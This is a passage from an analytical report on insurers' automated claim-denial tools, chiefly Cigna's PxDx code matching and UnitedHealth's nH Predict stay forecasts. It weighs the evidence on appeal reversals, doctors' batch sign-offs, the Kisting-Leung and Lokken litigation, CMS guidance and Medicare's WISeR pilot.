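Suppose the man's physiotherapist had recommended two more weeks of daily therapy because he could not yet climb the five steps to his front door. The insurer could write any of these sentences:

- **Vague:** "You have improved, and further skilled care is not medically necessary."
- **Specific:** "Your plan covers a nursing home only while you need skilled care every day, and you can now walk 40 metres with a frame."
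- **Fully individual:** "You no longer need the daily skilled care that your plan covers: your physiotherapist wants two more weeks because of the steps at your home, but the discharge plan of 12 May shows that you will stay in your daughter's ground-floor flat, where a therapist can visit three times a week."

The vague sentence would not satisfy the employer-plan rule. Adding an offer to explain the clinical judgment on request would not fix this, because the rule does not let a plan give the specific reasons only on request. The sentence also closely resembles the wording that the Fifth Circuit criticised. It would not be enough for Medicare's detailed explanation or for the reply to a prior-authorization request, although the first notice ending a nursing-home stay could omit even this much information.

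The specific sentence probably satisfies the text of the employer-plan rule, because it connects a plan term to a fact about the patient. It would probably also be an adequate reason for denying prior authorization. But it does not address the physiotherapist's opinion, so it would fail under *D. K.* if the patient had raised that opinion on appeal. The Ninth Circuit majority would probably have accepted it.

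The individual sentence answers her and cites a document he can check. If its facts are right, it should meet both the employer-plan rule and the courts' requirement for dialogue. In a detailed Medicare notice, the insurer would still have to add the coverage rule it applied.

He couldn't tell from any of the three sentences whether the insurer used a model. The insurer could send any of them after a nurse noticed his progress, or after software scheduled a review because his predicted 16 days were nearly over. Some states require disclosure. Utah, for example, requires insurers to tell each enrollee if they use AI to review care, according to KFF. But a patient who knows this still can't tell what the AI did in his case, and ERISA probably preempts such laws for plans that employers fund themselves.

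### What reversals on appeal reveal about errors

Medicare Advantage insurers made 52.8 million prior-authorization decisions in 2024, and KFF found that they wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7%). Only 11.5% of those denials led to an appeal. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

This does not mean that 80.7% of all denials were wrong, because the people who appealed may have had stronger cases than those who didn't. Out of every 1,000 denials, about 115 led to an appeal and 93 of those ended in a reversal. Suppose for simplicity that insurers decide every appeal correctly. If 200 of the 1,000 denials were wrong, nearly half of the wrongly refused patients appealed, compared with 3% of the others. If 800 were wrong, about 12% of the wrongly refused patients appealed, compared with 11% of the others. Both possibilities produce exactly the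 published figures. If every denial that nobody appealed was right, the error rate was only 9%, and if every one of them was wrong, it was 98%. (The allegation that nH Predict had a 90% error rate rests on a similar inference from appeals.)

Some of the reasons people don't appeal have nothing to do with the strength of their case. The ERISA Advisory Council cites a 2023 survey in which 84% of people with denied claims took some action but only about 15% filed a formal appeal. The American Medical Association told the council that some doctors are too discouraged to appeal, whatever the merits. In KFF's data, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan had both the lowest appeal rate, at 1.6% of denials, and the lowest reversal rate, at 51.0% of appeals. If patients appealed only their strongest cases, a low appeal rate should go with a high reversal rate. Kaiser is an unusual insurer, though, since it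 generally runs its own hospitals.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. The denial may then have been reasonable given the original file, even though the patient needed the treatment. To estimate the error rate properly, independent clinicians would have to re-examine a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. They would need both the original file and any later evidence to separate bad decisions from incomplete requests.

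## Cigna's PxDx system and batch sign-off by doctors

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for low-cost tests and treatments after patients have had them. The software only compares codes, so its part in a denial is easy to explain. The dispute is about what the doctors did before they signed the denials. In two lawsuits against Cigna, patients allege that no doctor really reviewed their claims.

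### How the matching works

Cigna describes the process on its website. For each procedure PxDx covers, a published policy lists the diagnoses that justify it. When a doctor sends a bill, the software checks whether the diagnosis code on the bill is on the list. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign a denial on the ground that the procedure was not medically necessary. The system covers about 50 procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks.

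If the policy accepts a vitamin D test for osteoporosis but not for bone pain, the insurer could write, "Your doctor billed this test for bone pain, and our policy covers it only for the conditions on the enclosed list." That sentence faithfully explains the match without needing a baseline or Shapley values. It also shows what would have changed the result, since Cigna lets doctors resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code and then pays it automatically.

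But only the bill changes. The same patient can have the same test and get a different decision because the doctor chose another code. The new code may well describe her condition better, but the software can't check this, as a doctor could by reading her medical record.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of PxDx, conducted with The Capitol Forum. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told the reporters that reviewing a small bill could cost more than paying it. Processing an ordinary denial, in which a nurse and then a medical director review the claim, can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had therefore been paying many small bills without checking them, until PxDx made it cheap to refuse them.

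Adding a procedure to PxDx could matter far more than any doctor's later signature. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been covering for every condition without review. Its officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna went ahead with it. If the doctors who signed those denials did not assess them, the people who wrote the PxDx list had in effect already decided them.

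### The 300,000 denials and the 1.2 seconds

ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reporters relied on internal documents and interviews with former employees, several of them anonymous. One document was a spreadsheet that listed Cigna's medical directors and, in a column headed "PxDx", the number of cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were counts of denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about them.

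One former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said that 50 denials took about ten seconds, or a fifth of a second each. ProPublica attributed the 1.2-second average to the documents but did not explain how Cigna had measured the time, so it is unclear whether the figure includes, for example, time spent opening a batch.

One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A doctor who worked eight hours every weekday in those months and did nothing else would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. If the spreadsheet is accurate and the column means what the former doctors said, that doctor can't have studied many patients' records, even if the 1.2-second average is wrong.

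Cigna's percentages are consistent with the count of 300,000 denials in two months. If PxDx rejects 6% of the claims it checks, it checked about 5 million claims in that time. Cigna (2023) said in a press release that PxDx denials were under 1% of its total claims, which would make the total more than 30 million. Thirty million claims would be fewer than two per person for an insurer with about 18 million members, which is plausible.

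The same director signed a letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician with persistent bone pain. The test had confirmed a deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented deficiency, although one would be hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid. The second doctor evidently knew what was in the file, so opening it doesn't guarantee a sensible decision. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

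### Cigna's account of the doctors' work

Cigna disputes much of this. It gave its fullest description of the doctors' role in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions. It wrote that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services and sends the mismatches to medical directors, who review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and approve the denial if they agree. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not give another in the filing. It argued that doctors can work quickly because experts have already put the medical evidence into the policies.

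Muney described it differently, telling ProPublica, "The PXDX stuff is not reviewed by a doc or nurse." If he is right, this was rubber-stamp review on a very large scale. But even in Cigna's version, a doctor who looks at the diagnosis code and the policy is repeating a comparison the software has already made. The doctor can catch a software error or an obvious mistake on the bill, but little else. Spending twenty seconds on it wouldn't help much without the patient's record.

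Cigna could answer that a record would make no difference, because the policy covers the test only for certain diagnoses. This argument would be strong if the health plan itself listed those diagnoses. A mismatch would then be an exclusion, like one for cosmetic surgery, and a clerk could apply it. But Cigna denied these claims as not medically necessary, which is a judgment about the individual patient that a list of codes can only approximate.

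Cigna also objects to the word "algorithm", which it rejected in the press release, on its website and in its formal answer to the lawsuit (Cigna, 2025). In the usual sense, an algorithm is any fixed procedure that a computer follows, which includes looking up a code on a list. Cigna's denial that it uses artificial intelligence is more plausible, since nobody has described PxDx as learning from data. (The state regulators' survey of insurers left out scorecards with fixed rules, so it might not have captured a system like this one.) The label matters little to the lawsuits, because a plan's promise of a doctor's decision applies whether the alternative is a neural network or a lookup table.

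Cigna maintains that its denial letters give specific reasons. In its motion to dismiss the California case, Cigna (2024) stated that the letters listed the service, the diagnosis, the amount denied and the coverage policy, and that the policies were online. Such a letter explains the match fairly well but doesn't show whether anyone thought about the patient. The claims rule for employer plans entitles the patient to an explanation of the clinical judgment, which Cigna can't provide if the doctor made no such judgment.

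### What the judge decided in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Six patients brought the California case as a proposed class action. In the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they alleged that Cigna had used PxDx to deny their claims without the doctor's review that their plans promised. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed on 31 March.

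| Claim | The plaintiffs' theory | Who could continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits owed under ERISA | The plans covered the treatments | Nobody |
| Breach of fiduciary duty under ERISA | Cigna broke the plans' terms by letting PxDx decide | Dababneh, Rentsch and Abbas |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Cigna broke a state law that reserves such denials for clinicians | Dababneh and Abbas |

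The benefits claim failed because none of the six plaintiffs had identified a plan term that entitled them to the treatment. Suzanne Kisting-Leung came closest. Her doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a suspected risk of ovarian cancer, and she quoted a Cigna coverage policy that accepted the procedure for women at increased risk. The judge said the policy was a guideline for deciding claims, not the plan itself, and that the two might differ. The same reasoning could hurt Cigna, because the plan might still cover a treatment that doesn't meet the policy.

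The fiduciary claim concerns Cigna's duty to administer the plans according to their terms. The plaintiffs alleged that these terms required medical necessity decisions to be made "by a Medical Director". Cigna answered that its medical directors did make the decisions, since they were the ones using PxDx. It also argued that the plans prescribed no particular method of review. The plans stated that procedures for determining medical necessity vary with the type of service.

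The judge assumed, without deciding, that the most deferential standard applied to Cigna's reading of the plans. Under that standard, the reading would stand unless it conflicted with the plans' plain language. Cigna read the plans as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge found that this reading conflicted with the plain language and was an abuse of discretion.

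This seems right, since on Cigna's reading a signature alone would fulfill the promise of a medical director's decision. Letting the plans vary their procedures doesn't obviously let them change who decides. The judge did not have to answer the harder question of how much a doctor must do beyond pushing the button. A medical director who reads the code and the policy, thinks for a few seconds and agrees has done more than click. Regulation B leaves the same question open for an underwriter who opens a file and then defers to the score.

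The state claim rested on a section of California's Health and Safety Code that allows only a licensed physician, or another competent licensed professional, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim could not even oversee the software. Cigna also argued that ERISA overrides the state law. The judge disagreed because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance. The California law regulates insurance because, under it, Californians can no longer accept a lower premium in return for having "anyone or anything" other than a clinician make these decisions. California has since passed a law specifically about the use of AI in them.

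None of this establishes what Cigna's doctors did. On a motion to dismiss, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decide whether they would amount to a violation. The judge took the 1.2-second figure from the complaint, which took it from ProPublica's article, and Cigna had not yet had to produce evidence against it. In its answer a month later, Cigna admitted using PxDx "to determine whether claims for certain services are medically necessary" but denied the plaintiffs' account of doctors signing off on denials in batches.

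The plaintiffs' surviving claims also don't depend on whether the denials were wrong, because a patient can be entitled to a doctor's decision even if the doctor would have refused her. Cigna has repeatedly quoted ProPublica's description of PxDx as a cheap way to find claims "it had a right to deny". That may be a defense against a demand for payment, but the plaintiffs are now mainly challenging how Cigna handles claims, and they want an injunction to change it.

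### How a patient can know that PxDx was involved

Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow lost their fiduciary and state claims for a different reason. To challenge PxDx in federal court, they needed *standing*, which here meant an injury they could trace to PxDx. Cigna submitted a declaration from Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, stating that the system had not handled their insurance claims. The judge considered evidence only on this part of the motion. The three plaintiffs offered none, so the judge found no genuine dispute and dismissed their fiduciary and state claims.

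According to Cigna's records, all three denials had other reasons, and the company may well be right. It had refused to pay for Kisting-Leung's ultrasounds because they related to a service her plan didn't cover. Most ultrasounds are not subject to PxDx, according to Cigna's website. It had closed Thornhill's claim for genetic testing of a mole after asking for medical records and not receiving them. It had refused the fertility treatment in Bredlow's complaint because of a missing or invalid code.

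Still, Kessel's reasoning is a little worrying. She stated that Cigna sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx. She found no such letters for the three women and concluded that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. But the plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often failed to disclose its use of PxDx. If they were right, a missing letter would prove little. They had no evidence for the allegation, and most of the evidence that could support it would be in Cigna's systems.

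Kisting-Leung's case shows why patients have to guess how their claims were denied. She alleged that she learned of one denial, which left her with a $198 bill, from a radiology provider's letter citing lack of medical necessity. Cigna's form gave a different reason. Medical Economics (2023) reported that when the case began, with two plaintiffs, Cigna told CBS News it could not confirm that PxDx had affected either of them.

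Randall Rentsch, by contrast, alleged that a denial letter in June 2016 had indicated that PxDx reviewed his claim, but that he learned what this meant only from ProPublica's article in 2023. Because the letter had named PxDx, the judge refused to extend the deadlines for his benefits and state claims and held that they were too late. His fiduciary claim survived because its three-year deadline runs from actual knowledge of the violation, and seeing the name in a letter did not establish that knowledge. Cigna later denied sending him the letter.

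A patient may be unable to show that Cigna used PxDx if her letter doesn't mention it. Even if it does, she may run out of time before finding out what PxDx is, so the name alone is a poor disclosure. If accurate, a sentence such as "software compared the codes on your bill, and a doctor approved the result without seeing your medical record" would tell her what she might want to contest.

Patients in employer plans can also request their claim records, which should include any PxDx result, but a letter with a doctor's signature gives them little reason to ask.

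### Where the two lawsuits stand

The judge allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint, but they chose to proceed with the surviving claims. On 12 August 2026, both sides agreed to drop Abdulhussein Abbas from the case. The lawsuit continues, although Georgetown Law's list of filings shows an "order of dismissal" the next day. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026) removes only Abbas and leaves the claims of the other two plaintiffs, Samantha Dababneh and Rentsch, unchanged. The state claim now depends only on Dababneh, whose dispute with Cigna is over a vitamin D test.

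The court had not set a trial date by then. It must first decide whether the two plaintiffs can represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx. In May 2025 the parties proposed to finish their arguments on this by 24 December 2026, although later scheduling orders may have moved the date. The plaintiffs argue that Cigna treated everyone the same way. Cigna answers that each procedure has its own policy and that the reasons for denial differ from claim to claim. Much of the dispute depends on whether the doctors signed whatever the software sent them, which would give the denials a great deal in common, or weighed each claim, which would make the cases harder to try together.

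A second proposed class action, *Snyder v. Cigna*, makes similar allegations under ERISA and state law in Connecticut. The plaintiffs filed it on 2 November 2023, and by March 2024 Cigna had asked the court to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023). The parties in the California case agreed to search the same employees' documents as in *Snyder* and to try to question witnesses jointly. The deadline for gathering evidence in *Snyder* was 27 February 2026. Any records of how long the doctors spent on each claim and what they could see on their screens would probably be available in both cases.

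## UnitedHealth's nH Predict and the timing of coverage reviews

Cigna's PxDx software found the mismatch that was the reason for a denial. UnitedHealth's nH Predict, by contrast, estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth says the tool affects coverage mainly by helping to set the date of a review.

The most detailed description of the process comes from UnitedHealth's filings in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a proposed class action in which Medicare Advantage patients and their estates allege that the company let nH Predict make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed on 4 February, came with sworn declarations from managers at naviHealth, the subsidiary that runs the tool. The company was trying to avoid handing over documents, so it had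 a motive to describe the tool's role narrowly.

### From the forecast to the denial

naviHealth began managing nursing-facility stays for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. According to Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, nH Predict draws on the past stays of similar patients. Besides the length of stay, it estimates how much function the patient will regain, how much help he will need afterwards and how likely he is to return to hospital. The process then has three steps:

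1. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the forecast to help choose a date for reviewing whether the stay is still medically necessary. The coordinator is "ultimately responsible" for the schedule.
2. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. Coordinators may approve care but not deny it.
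3. The medical director compares the patient's clinical information with Medicare's criteria. Among other things, the patient must need skilled care every day that, in practice, only a nursing facility can provide.

About 1,500 coordinators work on continuing stays, and another 460 clinicians review requests for prior authorization. Both groups can refer cases to the equivalent of 122 full-time medical directors, or about one doctor for every 16 people. UnitedHealth did not state how many cases they refer, so these figures can't show how long a doctor spends on each case.

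UnitedHealth's lawyers wrote that medical directors make denials "without relying on nH Predict", and cited Druga's sworn statement, which is slightly narrower. She stated that naviHealth does not use the tool or its reports to deny care, and that only doctors make adverse decisions, by applying the Medicare criteria. She did not say whether those doctors can see the tool's forecast.

The difference is larger for admissions. The lawyers wrote that medical directors had "never relied on nH Predict in prior authorization reviews to deny care". The paragraph they cited doesn't contain that claim. Druga explained there that, under the workflow from 2019 until May 2023, reviewers ran an nH Predict report when they referred a request for nursing-facility care to a medical director. She didn't state that the medical director received the report, though that would be an obvious reason to run it at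 that point.

### A forecast that decides when the doctor looks

Suppose that the medical director in the invented nursing-home case never saw the 16-day forecast and read the therapy notes carefully. Suppose also that the man with the broken hip stopped needing daily skilled care on day 12. A longer forecast would have led to a later review:

| Forecast | Review | What the director finds | Coverage ends |
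| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 days | Day 14 | He walks 40 metres with a frame and no longer needs daily skilled care | Day 17 |
| 23 days | Day 21 | He walks 60 metres with a frame and no longer needs daily skilled care | Day 24 |

The director reasons the same way, and correctly, in both cases. The forecast plays no part in that reasoning, but it accounts for a seven-day difference in coverage.

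The insurer can reasonably answer that, because the man didn't meet Medicare's criteria after day 12, the later review would only have given him extra days he wasn't entitled to. Somebody has to choose a review date, and a forecast based on similar patients may be a more sensible guide than a fixed weekly check. Medicare also requires nursing facilities to assess patients on a schedule, starting by the eighth day.

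The answer is weaker if his recovery is uneven and doctors could reasonably disagree about it. Suppose that on any given day, three in ten medical directors would end his coverage. If one director reviews his stay over a fortnight, he has a 30% chance of losing coverage. If three do so and judge independently, the chance that at least one will end it is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. An approval lasts only until the next review, whereas a denial ends the stay. A short forecast that brings earlier and more frequent reviews could therefore more than double his risk, even though every director applies the same standard. (Real directors would read many of the same notes, so their judgments would not be independent and the increase would be smaller.)

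The review date can also affect what the medical director finds. If an infection sets the patient back on day 18, a director who reviews the case on day 21 will see it, but one who reviewed it on day 14 could not have.

A letter that cites only clinical facts fully explains why the insurer thinks the patient no longer needs daily skilled care, but not why it reviewed his coverage on day 14. If he has clearly recovered, the omission matters little, because nothing he could say about the forecast would show that he still needed care. But it does matter in a borderline case, because if he had known that the date was based on how long similar patients stayed, he could have pointed out that he had a stroke last year and asked for a later review.

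### Whether staff could depart from the forecast

UnitedHealth has described the tool as "a guide", but the plaintiffs deny that staff were free to use their own judgment. In *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), their lawyers, Simeon Morbey and colleagues, allege that UnitedHealth calls the tool's outputs recommendations but disciplines or dismisses employees who depart from them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, the health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents showed managers telling clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days.

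One per cent of a 16-day stay is less than four hours, so the 1% target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each with a forecast of 16 days. Their forecasts total 320 days, and 1% of that is 3.2 days. If one patient stays an extra week, the coordinator will miss the target unless others leave early. The coordinator can't deny care but would have a reason to refer patients to a medical director sooner.

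The plaintiffs describe their experiences as "remarkably similar". UnitedHealth stopped paying after roughly 8 to 19 days for the plaintiffs whose facility care it covered. These figures alone can't show that staff followed the tool, because the motion doesn't compare them with each patient's forecast.

One published case includes a forecast. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days, and the patient's lawyer said naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. UnitedHealth maintains that it didn't use the tool for its own Medicare Advantage members until July 2019, so another company probably insured this patient.

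As with credit scores and refusals, even many such matches wouldn't prove that staff relied on the forecast. Staff who follow the forecast also make it look accurate. If they end coverage on the predicted date, a patient who can't afford to stay without it will leave, and the records will show that the tool correctly predicted his departure.

The alleged 90% error rate for nH Predict comes from the claim in *Lokken* that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, not from any measurement of the tool's errors. Appealed cases may not represent the rest, and a reversal overturns the finding about the patient's care, not the forecast. Measuring the forecast's errors would require comparing it with how long each patient needed care, which is hard to establish after a patient has gone home early. In their January 2026 motion, the plaintiffs gave a different figure, alleging that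 over 80% of appealed prior-authorization denials were reversed.

### Denial rates before and after the tool

The Senate subcommittee obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The table gives the share of prior-authorization requests that the three insurers initially denied for their Medicare Advantage members.

| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
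| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term acute care | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials for skilled nursing rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to about 34,000 in 2022, while its denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The subcommittee found no sign that UnitedHealthcare's members had become less likely to need skilled nursing. UnitedHealthcare's handling of these requests evidently changed, but the figures are much weaker evidence that nH Predict caused the change.

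It is unclear which years count as "before" naviHealth. The subcommittee treated 2022 as the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for UnitedHealthcare. But if naviHealth started in July 2019, as Druga stated, it was managing this care for half of 2019, the year with the lowest denial rate.

In 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee tentatively approved another model, which sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review. Denials had risen in early tests because of evidence that the original reviewers had missed, according to the committee's minutes.

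In the same table, UnitedHealthcare's denial rates also rose by 28 percentage points for inpatient rehabilitation and 30 for long-term acute care, but Druga stated that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. If she is right, something else drove up those denials and may have affected nursing facilities too. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. On the other hand, UnitedHealthcare's rate for skilled nursing increased ninefold, while its rates for the other two types of care less than doubled. The tool could have contributed to that increase, but the table can't show how much.

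All these rates are for requests to enter a facility. They don't measure how often UnitedHealthcare ended stays already in progress. The company says it uses the forecast to schedule reviews during those stays.

In May 2023, naviHealth stopped running nH Predict reports for prior-authorization reviews, which would allow a better test of whether the reports had influenced reviewers. If denials for nursing facilities then fell while those for inpatient rehabilitation did not, that would be fairly good evidence that they had. The subcommittee's data end in 2022, so they don't cover the period after the change.

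### Why only the contract claims survived

On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims in *Lokken*, holding that the federal Medicare Act overrode them. UnitedHealth explains in its filing that those claims would have required him to decide questions such as whether the patients were owed more care or whether the clinical judgments were reasonable.

The claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about members' care. Tunheim reasoned that he could compare the company's conduct with that promise without deciding what Medicare covers. According to a later discovery ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he clarified that the contract claims are limited to breaches of the plan documents.

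As in the case against Cigna, the plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove that any denial was medically wrong. But they may struggle if the tool only set review dates. A doctor who reviewed a case on day 14 and ended coverage did literally make the decision, so UnitedHealth could argue that it kept its promise. The plaintiffs need to show that the forecast largely determined what the clinicians decided.

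The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth promised to list all the bases for a denial accurately. UnitedHealth Group answered that they had not identified a specific provision, then pointed to one that promises "a written statement that explains why we said no". If the court takes up this part of the claim, it may have to decide whether a forecast that set the date of a review is part of the reason for the denial.

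### Looking for the model's role outside the model

On 9 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which further documents and information UnitedHealth must give the plaintiffs.

| UnitedHealth must provide | UnitedHealth may withhold |
| --- | --- |
| Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether UnitedHealth meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
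| Records of performance reviews, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Documents on oversight of nH Predict by the company's AI Review Board | Internal investigations of other algorithms |
| Savings on post-acute care that it expected from buying naviHealth | The overall value and profits of its businesses |
| Names of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class | Names of the thousands of staff involved in all such decisions |

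UnitedHealth had argued that the targets set for care coordinators were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. Elkins found documents about the targets "directly relevant". The finding fits the company's own description of the process, in which a coordinator chooses when to review a stay and whether a doctor sees the case.

Researchers who study how models work would probably ask first for the code and data that Elkins let the company withhold. With those, they might explain why the tool predicted 16 days for a patient instead of 23, but they couldn't tell whether anyone treated day 16 as a deadline. Two insurers could run identical software, even if one let coordinators move the dates freely and the other fired them for it. Bonus schemes, training materials and any records of how often coordinators departed from the suggested date would help distinguish the two.

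Without the training data, though, the plaintiffs can't easily tell from design documents whether the tool was trained on stays that insurers had already cut short. If it was, its forecasts would be too short for new patients as well. That would matter to whether the forecasts were fair, but less to whether clinicians made the decisions.

The names of staff in 300 cases could help the plaintiffs, who can ask those people what they did. If the cases were a random sample and the plaintiffs also obtained each patient's forecast, they could estimate how often coverage ended within a day of the forecast, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. They would then have to rule out that the dates matched because the forecasts were accurate.

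### CMS's guidance on predicted stays

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sent insurers a memo about such tools in February 2024. According to the Senate subcommittee, CMS wrote that insurers could use AI to "assist" in predicting a patient's length of stay but had to base decisions about medical necessity on "the individual patient's circumstances".

Under this guidance, an insurer can't end the man's coverage merely because day 16 is approaching. But it can apparently use the forecast to schedule a review for day 14, as long as the medical director then assesses his condition. The forecast can therefore still affect how many days of coverage he gets.

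The subcommittee objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the predicted stay from influencing that assessment. That is hard to do because doctors routinely consider how similar patients fared. A director who knows that most such patients go home by day 16 might reasonably read the notes with that in mind, but it would not be reasonable to stop looking for signs that this patient was an exception.

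The subcommittee recommended that CMS require insurers to disclose how they use predictive tools in prior authorization. It also wanted the internal committees that set insurers' review policies to write rules preventing the tools from influencing reviewers' decisions. CMS had earlier declined to make insurers report the software and people involved in each prior-authorization decision, concluding that the benefit did not justify the extra work. Without such reports, CMS cannot easily check whether insurers follow its guidance.

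### *Barrows v. Humana* and the recent filings in *Lokken*

Humana faces a similar proposed class action over the same tool. Humana's *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 12 September, responds to allegations by four patients and the estate of a fifth, JoAnne Barrows, that the company uses nH Predict in place of doctors. The Senate subcommittee had been unable to determine how far Humana used predictive technology to deny prior-authorization requests.

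Evidence from both lawsuits would be more informative than evidence from either alone. If the two insurers had similar patients and similar versions of the tool, but coverage ended close to the forecast much more often at one than at the other, the difference would probably come from how they used the tool.

In August 2026, the parties in *Lokken* argued over damages. The plaintiffs contend that members overpaid for their plans because the plans were worth less without the promised review by clinicians. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) asked to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which bars common-law claims that challenge rates a regulator has approved. CMS approves the rates for Medicare Advantage plans, and UnitedHealth added that many members pay no premium. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Morbey et al., 2026) replied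 that the company had known about the overpayment theory since the original complaint in 2023 and had waited too long.

Under the overpayment theory, a member could have lost money even if a careful doctor would have ended her coverage on the same day. Her loss would be the difference in value between the plan she paid for and the one she received. If the filed rate doctrine blocks this theory, the plaintiffs could still seek compensation for the breaches, but they might have to show how much each patient lost as a result.

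Elkins allowed the new defence on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group added it three days later in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). Elkins also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

As of 10 August, neither side had deposed a fact witness. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) of 21 May gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Georgetown Law lists another scheduling order on 18 September, which may have moved those dates.

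## Medicare's WISeR pilot and laws that reserve denials for clinicians

The patients suing UnitedHealth rely on plan documents that promised decisions by clinicians. A federal pilot and several state laws now impose a similar requirement. The pilot, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, applies to traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly and which had rarely required prior authorization. CMS launched it on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and plans to run it until the end of 2031.

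WISeR covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, including steroid injections into the spine, fusion of bones in the neck, implanted nerve stimulators, some knee surgery and skin substitutes for wounds that won't heal. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) counted about 207,500 people in the six states who received one of these services in 2024.

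### How a request becomes a refusal

In each state, one technology company reviews the requests. A doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient. If the doctor doesn't, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells the companies to check each request against Medicare's existing coverage criteria, using "enhanced technology" and clinicians, and to answer within three days. CMS calls a refusal a *non-affirmation*.

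CMS doesn't prescribe what the technology should do. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, and a licensed clinician, "not a machine", will make any recommendation against coverage. The guide is a little looser, requiring the company to have a clinician "conduct a medical review of the request and confirm" that it fails the criteria before refusing it. The word "confirm" suggests that the software may reach a conclusion first, and KFF describes the clinician's review as a second opinion. The guide doesn't specify how much of the patient's record the clinician must read.

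If the doctor goes ahead after a non-affirmation, Medicare's regular claims contractor must deny the bill. In a May 2026 decision reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. Partly for that reason, GAO found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In July, the Senate voted along party lines against ending the programme (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

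### What the refusal letter must contain

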